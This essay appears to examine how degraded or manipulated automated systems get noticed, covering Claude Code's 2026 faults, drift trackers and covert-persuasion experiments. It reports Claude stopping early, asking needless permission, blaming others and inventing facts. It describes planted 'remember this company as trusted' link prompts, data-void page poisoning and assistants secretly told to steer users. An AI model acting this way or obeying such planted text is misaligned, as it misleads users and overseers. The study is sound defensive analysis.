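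The second fault was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation, as a record of why it made each edit. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, so that there would be less text to process when the session resumed. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn. The conversation still showed what Claude had done but no longer showed why, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug also made the servers process text they would otherwise have had in storage, which Anthropic believes is why some people's usage allowances ran out early.

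The third change came with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write too much. Anthropic told it to keep the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. On one coding test, this instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor by 3%.

The first two faults overlapped for 12 days, and then none was active for the six days before the third began. They also affected different people, since the new default affected those who hadn't chosen a setting and the reasoning bug affected those who came back to an old session. Companies that connected their own software directly to the models through the API had no trouble. From inside Anthropic, the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline.

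### Why Anthropic could not reproduce the problem

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code showed anything wrong. Many employees used a version meant for trying out new features, so their experience was a poor guide to what customers were getting.

Two unrelated experiments also hid the reasoning bug. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions, even when employees tested the public version. The faulty code had already passed human review, automated review and several layers of software tests. The bug appeared only when someone resumed a session after leaving it for an hour, and few automated tests include a gap that long. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later gave the faulty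 code and related code to two of its models to review, and Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found the 3% drop only when they removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests than they had used before the release.

Anthropic has since promised to have more employees use the exact program customers use, to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude's instructions, and to release risky changes gradually.

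Meanwhile, the company's public replies were about settings. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) reported that many developers had seen a decline, and that an Anthropic spokesperson had pointed to the public list of updates, which mentioned the lower default effort. Anthropic had fixed the reasoning bug on 10 April but did not give users a full explanation until 23 April. Nolan reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. A user quoted by InfoQ (2026) objected to changing Claude's instructions without notice after publishing test scores earned with the old ones.

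### What programmers had to compare with

Programmers can check an assistant's work more easily than most people can. They run the code to see whether it works, and they often give Claude similar tasks week after week. Claude Code also saves a log of each session on the user's computer, so a programmer can compare this month's sessions with last month's.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, used such logs to make the most detailed public complaint of the second episode. She posted it in early April on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The analysis covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 of Claude's actions in them, such as opening or editing a file. According to Claw Times, the average number of times Claude read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. Laurenzo's team also had a program that detected when Claude stopped early, asked for needless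 permission or blamed a problem on someone else. It detected nothing before 8 March, then about ten cases a day through the end of the month.

These counts don't depend on anyone's mood, and they describe habits that would worry a programmer, since someone who edits code without reading it is likely to break something. They don't show how much of the finished code was wrong. The shift came four days after Anthropic lowered the default effort and 18 days before the reasoning bug began, so the bug can't have started it.

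Claude Code had recently begun to hide Claude's reasoning from users. Paxton's *Claude Code Lost Its Thinking Budget* reports that the share of hidden reasoning rose from 1.5% to 100% in about a week. The logs therefore stopped showing how much Claude was thinking at about the time that question became important. Boris Cherny, a member of the Claude Code team who posts as bcherny, disputed part of the analysis, replying that the model was still reasoning and that only the display had changed. His objection weakens the estimates of how long Claude thought, but it doesn't affect the count of how often Claude read a file.

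He also pointed to the lower default effort and to "adaptive thinking", a feature introduced in February that lets the model decide how long to think. But a commenter who said the analysis was theirs wrote that they had set effort to maximum and switched adaptive thinking off. If that's true, neither change explains the pattern in the logs. The cause could be something Anthropic hasn't identified, or the work could have become harder. Laurenzo described her team's work as very consistent, but software projects grow, and an assistant may need more attempts to make changes as they do. Claude itself wrote the analysis, on instructions from people who already believed it had got worse.

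Few users could have repeated the exercise, because Claude Code deletes its logs after a few weeks unless the user changes a setting. The AMD team happened to have kept older ones.

A much smaller set of records led to a clearer diagnosis. One user sent Anthropic five conversations in which Claude had made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages. Cherny read them and found that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented something, even though effort was set to high throughout. The turns with long reasoning were correct. This suggested that adaptive thinking sometimes allotted too little reasoning. Five conversations chosen by an unhappy user can't show how common the problem was. But Anthropic's April report doesn't include adaptive thinking among its three causes, so it may be incomplete.

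Other outside figures are harder to use. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but Nolan doesn't explain in the article how the team combined defects, security problems and unfinished tasks into one number. Nolan also cites tests by the company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. That difference is little evidence of a decline.

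Anthropic credited its users with making the fixes possible, especially those who had sent reports through the program or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. The same three faults affected Claude Cowork, a version of the assistant for office work. Someone who asks it to summarise a contract can't test the summary by running it, as a programmer can with code. Kennedy had a similar worry about inexperienced programmers, who may not notice the flaws in code that runs.

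### The same fifty tasks every day

A benchmark can repeat the same tasks, while a user's own tasks change from week to week. After Anthropic's September 2025 report, the company MarginLab set up a public tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming problems every day and records how many it solves. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* explains that the tracker runs the same program that customers use, so it can detect faults in Claude Code as well as in the model.

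The results vary by chance even when nothing has changed. MarginLab calculates that a one-day change in the share of solved problems must be at least about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. The threshold is 4.8 points over a week, or 350 problems, and 2.3 points over four weeks.

These thresholds show what the tracker could have caught in spring 2026. If the instruction to be brief lowered the score by 3 points, the tracker would have needed most of a month to detect the drop, but Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. The reasoning bug probably wouldn't have shown up at all, because it affected only sessions left idle for an hour, and benchmark runs don't normally pause partway through a problem. The tracker had a fair chance of detecting the lower default effort, which lasted 34 days.

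In late January 2026, the tracker showed a fall of about 4 points over the previous month. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, an Anthropic engineer replied that the company had introduced a fault in Claude Code on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. The fault was too brief to explain the fall, although some readers took the reply as confirmation. It would have had to lower the score by 60 points on each of two days to bring a 30-day average down by 4. The tracker was probably measuring something other than the fault the engineer described, or the month's decline was partly chance.

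Ofir Press, who helped create the family of benchmarks the problems come from, recommended using 300 problems and running them five or ten times a day. That would average out much of the randomness, including the effect of busy servers. Fifty problems cost about $100 to $150 a day at Anthropic's prices for direct access, so Press's version would cost at least $3,000 a day. Another commenter thought that MarginLab had treated its baseline as exact, although it is an estimate from a limited number of runs. If so, the tracker labels some changes as significant when they are not.

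Brown reports a similar exercise in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*. The typical pass rate was about 54% with Opus 4.6. It rose to about 65% with Opus 4.7 and stayed there for a month, then slipped, reaching 52% on the last day. Brown warns readers not to trust a single bad day, yet gives only that day's figure for the decline. With 50 problems a day, a 13-point fall would be just inside MarginLab's margin of error. Brown also sells a service that lets customers switch between models, so a finding that models drift helps Brown's business.

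The spring faults didn't affect the API, which suggests an easier check. A tester could give the same model the same problems through both Claude Code and the API. If the model scored lower through Claude Code, the fault would have to be in Claude Code, and the tester wouldn't need to know how the model had performed in the past.

### How often the complaints are right

Users also report decline when nothing has changed. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison found Anthropic's first notice, published in August 2025, notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. In April 2026, he wrote that two months of complaints about Claude Code had been "grounded in real problems".

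In the discussion of MarginLab's tracker, someone who runs a different AI product wrote that heavy users always say the model is getting worse, even when every measurement is steady. Several times, this person had announced an improvement that had not gone live, and users immediately wrote in to say that the old quality was back. The operator had some sympathy for them, because a task that seems the same to a user may involve a project that has grown for a month, and users who have gained confidence may write less careful instructions than they did as beginners. The operator also admitted that real faults sometimes last longer than they should because nobody can distinguish them from the usual complaints.

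*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) measures this effect with 18 frozen models, which did not change during the study. People on a comparison site saw answers from two models and could vote that both were bad. The share of these votes grew significantly for 17 of the 18 models, with an average rise of 1.4 percentage points a month, which would add up to about 17 points in a year. A company that tracked each model separately would conclude that nearly all of them had deteriorated.

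The rise was common to all the models, so the researchers could remove most of it. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from votes on the other frozen models and subtracted it. The average rise fell from 1.4 points a month to 0.19, and the number of models that falsely seemed to be getting significantly worse fell from 17 to three of the 18. A company would still have wasted time on those three. The method also depends on keeping old models available and collecting votes on them.

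Measurements support some complaints about unannounced change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several such studies. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can reassign to a newer version. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. When they asked the same version the same questions again, its answers differed in at most 7% of cases, so randomness alone could not explain the larger changes.

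Nobody seems to have counted how many complaints prove right. Confirmed faults tend to get a public report, while false alarms usually fade without one, so the known cases make users look more accurate than they are. But a company can also investigate honestly and miss a fault, which can make users look less accurate than they are. In October 2025, users complained about Codex, OpenAI's competitor to Claude Code. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), Tibo and the Codex team reported that they had found several small problems but no single large one to explain a steady decline. Ten weeks later, a user who posts as johnzfitch reported a fault that had shipped 99 days earlier, on 1 October, and included benchmarks and instructions for reproducing it. OpenAI had a fix the next day. It is still unclear how many of the October complaints that fault had caused.

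## Recommendations planted in AI assistants by outsiders

Claude's faults were accidents inside Anthropic's own systems, but outsiders can also make an assistant serve its users worse, sometimes on purpose. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that businesses were trying to do this with "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. A reader who clicked one got a summary of the page, but the button also sent the reader's AI assistant a hidden request to remember the company as a trusted source.

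### How a button reaches the assistant's memory

Many assistants now have a memory that stores facts from one conversation, such as that the user is vegetarian or likes short answers, for use in later ones. This saves people from repeating themselves, but one stored sentence can affect answers long after the conversation it came from.

Most of the big assistants also let a web link open a new conversation with a message already filled in. Whoever made the link wrote the message, but the assistant treats it as the user's own. In the cases Microsoft found, the message asked for a summary and also asked the assistant to remember the company that made the link as an authority on its subject. If the assistant complied, it stored the company's request among the user's real preferences.

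Suppose that in March someone clicks such a button on a bank's article about saving for a house. In May, they ask their assistant where to open a savings account. The assistant's memory lists that bank as a trusted source on savings, so the bank may appear first in the answer.

### Attempts and effects

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts tried to put a whole sales pitch into the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, which their makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

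The researchers were counting attempts. Before an attempt can change what anyone buys, a person has to click the button, the assistant has to store the request, the person has to ask about that subject later, and the stored request has to change the answer. Suppose 100,000 people see a button and 2% click it. The assistant stores the request half the time, one in ten of those users later asks a relevant question, and the memory changes one answer in five. The number of changed answers is then

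100,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 20

If the assistant's maker blocks such requests, the number is zero, however many buttons there are.

Microsoft gives none of these rates. It reports that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its post shows the name of an invented website among an assistant's saved memories after a click, so the method could work. But its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud supplier is fictional. Microsoft also sells software that can search for these links, so it has a reason to make the threat sound serious, though that doesn't cast doubt on the count of prompts.

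Laboratory tests suggest that the effect of planted memories depends heavily on how an assistant's memory works. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, found that they affected later tasks in all five memory systems it tested, but the size of the effect varied widely.

### Why the user has little to notice

Users may get the bad advice weeks after the click, and by then they have probably forgotten clicking. If a recommendation puzzles them, they are likely to reread the question they just asked, which did not cause the problem.

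The answer also reads like ordinary advice. The bank in the example may be a good one that an unbiased assistant would sometimes recommend, just as opioids belonged on Practice Fusion's list of pain treatments.

Comparing answers with a friend doesn't help much. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, points out that the buttons affect only the assistant's memory for the person who clicks, and don't change Google's rankings or retrain any model. The friend's assistant would therefore answer without the planted bias. But the two answers would often differ anyway, as two people's Facebook feeds do, so a difference is only weak evidence of a planted bias.

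Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This may help if the reply mentions the stored memory. But the explanation comes from the same assistant with the same memory, so it can easily be another display of the same information, like the pilot's portable unit on the Rosco Poplar. Reading the list of stored memories in the assistant's settings or asking the question again with memory turned off is a better check. Either takes a minute or two, but only someone who already suspects a problem has a reason to do it.

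Competitors have a harder time detecting the bias than airlines did in the 1980s, when they could see it on a travel agent's terminal. A bank that loses a customer because of a planted memory can't look inside the customer's assistant, and probably never learns that the customer was choosing between banks. But it could inspect the button on the other bank's website.

### How Microsoft found the prompts

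The hidden request had to be in the link, so anyone who read the whole link could see it. Microsoft's researchers noticed the pattern in a large collection of links. Their post doesn't credit the discovery to user complaints about biased advice.

This method finds attempts without anyone having to judge whether an answer is biased, but it misses some. Microsoft recommends searching for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source", and a company could avoid those words. Searching email traffic also misses buttons on pages that nobody emailed. The true number of companies was probably higher than 31.

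The drift begins for each affected user when that person's assistant stores the request, and Microsoft doesn't give those dates. It is also unclear when the first button appeared. The marketer Metehan Yesilyurt (2025) promoted the method publicly in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* on 29 June 2025, about seven months before Microsoft's post. Some companies may have used it earlier, and a button that existed in July 2025 may not have worked on any assistant until later. The drift may have gone undetected for seven months, but the evidence doesn't establish that.

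Disclosure was also incomplete, because Microsoft told the public about the technique without naming the 31 companies. Organisations that use its security software can search for staff who clicked one of the links, but someone using an assistant at home would have to hear about the problem and check their own settings.

### Pages written for every assistant to read

Outsiders can also influence an assistant's answers for all its users without getting anyone to click. Many assistants search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. A company or government can publish pages for them to find, much as search spammers do for search engines.

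In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes planting a false claim in AI assistants in 20 minutes. He published an article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a championship that never took place. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results were repeating the claim, but Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

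This demonstration shows an actual change in the answers, which Microsoft's count doesn't. But the target was unusually easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so Germain's page had hardly any competition.

Researchers call a topic with little or no reliable coverage a data void. Suppose an assistant reads five pages before it answers. If 200 genuine pages cover the topic and the search picks at random, a single planted page has about a 2.5% chance of being among the five. If there are no genuine pages, the assistant is certain to read the planted one. Real searches don't pick at random, and a skilled marketer can improve the planted page's odds, but it is still much easier to get a planted page read in a data void than on a widely covered topic.

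Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank that published more than half a million words in nine days. Of its hundred reports, 73 appeared within two days, and none of those named an author. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, exposed the site with The Guardian. He found that an advertising firm had built it and had received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. Like Microsoft's prompts, the site is evidence that someone tried to influence AI assistants, but not that they succeeded.

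### How often assistants repeat planted claims

Several groups have measured how Russian sites affect AI assistants by asking the assistants about false claims the sites promote. The best-known target of these audits is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of sites. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten AI tools and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time, as Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka (2026) recount in the Czech blog post *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence*.

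The models in that test are out of date, and two audits from 2026 give quite different figures. In July, the British think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda group founded by the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. About one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). In one answer, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power plants.

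In October, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reported much higher rates. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%.

These figures don't form a trend, because the audits used different questions and different definitions of repeating a claim. GDI deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, where assistants have the fewest legitimate pages to draw on, so its results can reveal a weakness but are a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter it. Nobody knows what share of questions concern such topics, but if it were one in 1,000 and assistants got 70% of those wrong, these errors would affect 0.07% of all answers.

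People can also disagree about the cause. A false claim usually appears on many sites, so an assistant that repeats it may not have got it from the network the auditors suspected. GDI adds that citing a state-controlled site can be harmless if the assistant names the source and supplies the missing context.

Rates are lower for commercial deception. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the company Podqi asked three assistants where to buy products from 151 brands and looked for risky sites in the answers, such as shops impersonating real retailers. Podqi found such sites in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Only 9% of the answers that showed a risky site included a warning against it. The results were worst for small brands, which fits the idea of a data void. The people behind these shops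 may have been trying to fool shoppers or search engines rather than assistants, but the effect on the user is the same.

Anyone can repeat these tests, since every assistant that searches the web can find a planted page. An auditor with a list of known false claims can check an assistant's answers against it and catch errors on behalf of everyone who asks about those claims. But the same auditor would get unaffected answers about savings accounts, because the planted memory is stored in another user's account with the assistant.

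### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

Audits and link searches can find some planted recommendations, but they don't show whether the people who receive them would notice. Several experiments have tested this by secretly instructing an assistant to favour one side.

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. Half of them got suggestions arguing that social media was good, and the other half got suggestions arguing that it was bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

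Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of participants who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. As with ChatGPT's flattery, people are less likely to object to a bias they like. The 10% figure is a little uncertain, because the researchers asked participants about their original opinion only after the task, when the assistant might already have changed their minds.

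People wrote 63% of their sentences without any help, and those who spent four to six minutes on the post still tended to favour the assistant's side, so they weren't just accepting the suggestions to finish sooner. Jakesch and colleagues did not test the effect of a warning.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, did so in a follow-up published in 2026, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The study's two experiments had 2,582 participants. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point more supportive of them, on a five-point scale, than people who had written alone. Opinions shifted even among the 30% or so who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had less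 effect.

In the other experiment, 1,097 people wrote about subjects such as fracking or the death penalty. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. They warned some participants before the task that the assistant was biased and told others straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion. Most people who saw biased suggestions thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

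*Reactive Writers* (2026) looked more closely at how this happens, using 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions. The writers did not notice the assistant's influence and felt fully in control of what they wrote.

### Covertly sponsored advice

Product recommendations are closer to what the companies in Microsoft's sample wanted. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which people discussed two products with a shopping assistant, based on GPT-4, that subtly favoured one of them. The results imply that about 36% of people would have chosen the other product if the assistant had favoured it. Despite the title, 61% of participants said they had noticed the steering. The effect was weaker among them but did not disappear. The purchase was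 hypothetical, so participants had little to lose by following the advice.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested newer models with a more realistic choice. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last column shows how accurately people identified the promoted books, counting anyone who reported no bias as zero.

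| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

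A fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one 20% of the time. The openly persuasive assistant raised that rate by about 41 percentage points, and the one that hid its intent raised it by about 21. Hiding the intent therefore roughly halved the effect but made the persuasion much harder to spot.

The assistants promoted sponsored books partly by describing them at greater length and more warmly, and by adding reservations about the alternatives. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the assistant did more of this, though this is only a correlation. Few people noticed the promotion, perhaps partly because a lukewarm description of one book doesn't look like an advertisement for another.

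When asked directly, 22.3% of people with the persuasive assistant reported some bias, as did 14.6% of those whose assistant hid its intent. Some people report bias whatever they see, so these figures need a baseline. It can be calculated from the identification score, which is the share who reported bias multiplied by how often they named the right books. Dividing the score by how often they named the right books gives a baseline of about 12% for the search page and 10% for the neutral assistant. Concealed persuasion therefore raised reports of bias only a few points above what a better place on the list produced.

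The experiment provides less evidence about harm. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others, and people in every group were about equally likely to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. When the researchers revealed the promotion, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points among those whose assistant had tried to persuade them. Participants had also agreed, as the rules required, not to look up the books elsewhere. Some might otherwise have found a reason to choose differently.

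Salvi and colleagues directly ordered the model to sell, as the owner of a shopping assistant could. An outsider's stored note that a company is trustworthy is a weaker instruction, so its effect may be much smaller than 61%.

### Why a warning may not be enough

The warning and labels roughly doubled people's ability to identify the promoted books, but the share who chose one fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With about 400 people per group, the true effect could be anywhere from no change to a fall of about 12 points. The researchers also recruited the warned group about two weeks after the comparison group, so small differences between the two samples could have affected the result.

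The assistant's arguments were just as persuasive when sponsored books were labelled as when they weren't. A warning like this might fail because people don't know what to do with it. Someone who knows that a book is sponsored still can't tell from the label whether the assistant's faint praise for another book is honest.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for flattery. A label that only identified the adviser as an AI changed neither people's opinion of it nor their response to its advice. Labels that explained sycophancy and its effects changed people's opinion of the AI, but people still followed its advice about as much as before. One explanation the paper offers is that people accept that others are easily flattered but don't think the warning applies to themselves.

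None of these warnings included an unbiased answer to compare with the biased one, or identified the sentence to distrust. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that a message shown beside each biased suggestion might work better, but this has not been tested.

### What happens over months

These experiments each measured the assistant's influence within a single session, so they can't show how people would respond to a biased assistant they used every day. The book experiment took about 11 minutes. Salvi and colleagues think longer use could either build trust and strengthen the effect or make people suspicious.

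The share of people who report bias in a one-session experiment isn't enough to predict how many would report it over repeated sessions. Suppose 14.6% report bias in one session with an assistant that hides its intent. If everyone has the same chance of reporting it each time, and the sessions are independent, about 79% will have reported it at least once after ten sessions (1 − 0.854¹⁰ ≈ 0.79). If the same 14.6% report it every time and nobody else ever does, the figure after ten sessions is still 14.6%.

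In the writing experiments, opinions shifted within minutes, but Dolan notes that nobody knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated exposure. A small shift would matter little if it faded overnight, but could become large if it accumulated over a year of emails.

A planted recommendation may also come up too rarely for users to learn to spot it. Someone who writes with an assistant every day sees its suggestions thousands of times a year and might eventually recognise a slant, but the person who clicked the bank's button may ask about savings accounts only once.

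## How long detection took and who noticed

Users at the Brigham reported the baby boy's mammogram reminders at once, but someone who asks about savings accounts only once may never discover that a planted memory shaped the answer. In most of the other cases, detection time fell between these extremes. In the table, onset is the first effect on users. For the Brigham's thyroid alert and Facebook's feed, that effect came a year or more after the change that caused it.

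| System | Cause | Onset | Detection lag | Disclosure lag | First to notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty's GPS | Degradation | 9 June 1995 | 33.5 hours | About an hour | Fishing crews | A cruise ship in waters such ships avoid |
| Rosco Poplar's GPS | Degradation | 4 May 2022 | 37 to 53 minutes | None needed | The pilot | A red light |
| Brigham thyroid alert | Degradation | About November 2010 | About 27 months | Unknown | A researcher | Test patients |
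| Brigham lead alert | Degradation | 2009 | At most 850 days, or over three years | Unknown | Unknown editor, or researchers | Unknown, or a graph of alert counts |
| Brigham alerts after an upgrade | Degradation | Unknown | Almost none | None needed | Users | Absurd reminders |
| Brigham antiplatelet alert | Degradation | 2012 | Almost none | None needed | Users | Advice to start a drug the patient already took |
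| Practice Fusion's pain prompt | Manipulation by the owner | About 6 July 2016 | 25 to 33 months | 9 to 17 months | Prosecutors | Probably company documents |
| Airline booking screens | Manipulation by the owners | Unknown, 1976 at the earliest | At most about 6 years | Unknown | Competitors or travel agents | The order of flights |
| Google's shopping results | Manipulation by the owner (disputed) | January 2008 | At most 22 months | Over 7 years, to the official finding | Foundem, a competitor | Its rank on Google and elsewhere |
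| Facebook's feed | Degradation | October 2021 | Under a month | 5 to 6 months | Engineers | Views of accounts already labelled unreliable |
| ChatGPT, March update | Degradation | 27 March 2025 | 22 to 29 days | At most 9 days | Users | Flattering replies |
| ChatGPT, April update | Degradation | 24 April 2025 | 1 to 3 days, or none if staff knew | At most 2 days | Users, or staff before release | Flattering replies |
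| Claude's routing | Degradation | 5 August 2025 | At most 30 days | At least 5 days | Users | Poor answers |
| OpenAI's Codex | Degradation | 1 October 2025 | 99 days | Unknown | A user | Benchmarks |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | Degradation | 26 March 2026 | At most 15 days | At least 13 days | Users | Forgetful, repetitive sessions |
| Memories planted in AI assistants | Manipulation by outsiders | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Microsoft's researchers | The text of web links |

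These cases suggest, but don't establish, that manipulation goes undetected for longer than degradation. Only the Practice Fusion manipulation has a known minimum detection time. Foundem may have recognised Google's favouritism soon after it began, and nobody knows when the first planted memory took effect. Degradation took from under an hour to more than two years to detect.

Some entries in the "first to notice" column depend on luck. The NTSB learned about the fishing crews only after its three-day hearing on the Royal Majesty had ended. If it hadn't, the table would list the ship's master, who discovered the error an hour and 43 minutes after the crews did.

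### Why some faults lasted days and others years

Sudden changes were not always caught sooner than gradual ones, although they should be easier to notice. ChatGPT's April update was a sudden change that people noticed quickly, while the Brigham's thyroid alert faded slowly and went unnoticed for 27 months. But the lead alert failed abruptly in 2009 and stayed broken for 850 days, or about 28 months.

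Odd-looking output also helps people notice a fault sooner. The mammogram reminders were so absurd that they drew complaints immediately. Practice Fusion's menu lasted more than two years because it looked like ordinary medicine. Facebook's faulty feed looked ordinary too, but engineers spotted a problem in the view counts within a month.

The Brigham cases suggest that people notice wrong output sooner than missing output. Users complained about the unneeded antiplatelet alerts long before anyone noticed that the thyroid alerts were missing. Practice Fusion's prompt is the exception, since people were slow to notice the problem even though the alerts appeared about 230 million times.

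Whether everyone sees the same output might also affect detection. Claude's routing bug affected only some programmers and went unrecognised for up to 30 days. But Practice Fusion showed the same menu to tens of thousands of doctors, and the uniformity didn't expose the problem. Users can't discover a fault by comparing their results if it affects all of them equally.

Foundem had an independent reference because it could compare its rank on Google with its rank on other search engines, and it noticed its Google rank fall in 2006 almost at once. The officers of the Royal Majesty also had one, a Loran-C receiver, but it did not help because they weren't using it.

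These explanations overlap, and sixteen cases are too few to separate them. The lead alert, for example, was missing and also left a normal-looking screen. A simple model shows how they might fit together. Let *k* be the number of outputs that people compare with a reference each day, *p* the share of outputs that the drift makes wrong, and *d* the probability that a comparison reveals the error. If the comparisons are independent, the average wait for the first discovery is about

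1 / (*k* × *p* × *d*) days

If users make 20 comparisons a day (*k*), one output in 100 is affected (*p*), and the chance of spotting each error is even (*d*), the expected wait is ten days. Odd output raises *k* enormously, because users compare it with common sense every time they look at it. Gradual drift affects few outputs at first, so *p* starts small. Personalized output lowers *d*, because two users' results can differ for many innocent reasons. When an alert is missing, *k* is close to zero, since few people check for alerts that didn't appear. *k* was also close to zero on the Royal Majesty, despite all the ship's instruments.

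The model gives the wait for the first discovery only, and recognising drift in a system that always makes some mistakes can take many.

### Who noticed, and why they looked

The people who noticed had some information that ordinary users lacked, and usually a reason to use it.

| Group | Examples | Information | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured competitors | Airlines, Foundem | Their own timetables or past rank | They were losing customers |
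| Professional users | Doctors, travel agents, programmers, the reef pilot | Long practice at the same task | Bad output made their work harder or more dangerous |
| Staff and in-house researchers | Facebook's engineers, OpenAI's tone team, Adam Wright at the Brigham | Internal counts, test records, early versions | It was their job, or close to it |
| Prosecutors | The US attorney's office in Vermont | Legal power to demand documents | An earlier case had taught them where to look |
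| Security researchers | Microsoft | A large collection of links | Finding threats is their job, and their employer sells protection |
| Bystanders | The fishing crews off Nantucket | Knowledge of local traffic | Concern for another ship |

Ordinary users come first only in the ChatGPT cases, where they needed no special information to judge the flattery.

Evidence of a problem achieves little when the people who have it lack a motive to act on it. When Practice Fusion presented its first results to Purdue in December 2016, it also reported that patients on extended-release opioids were the least likely of any treatment group to have less pain, with only 39% improving, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Those patients may have been in worse condition to begin with, so the figure doesn't prove that the drugs worked badly. It was still a reason to re-examine a prompt that presented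 those drugs and the alternatives as equal options, but Practice Fusion had little incentive to do so because its client was paying for more prescriptions.

Research on corporate fraud provides a larger sample for comparison. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had started the process that exposed it, and their findings sometimes contradicted the popular account. For example, the press had called Sherron Watkins, an employee of the energy company Enron, the whistleblower, but they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with discovering the fraud there.

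In 152 of the cases, the discovery came from someone other than the company's own board or management.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
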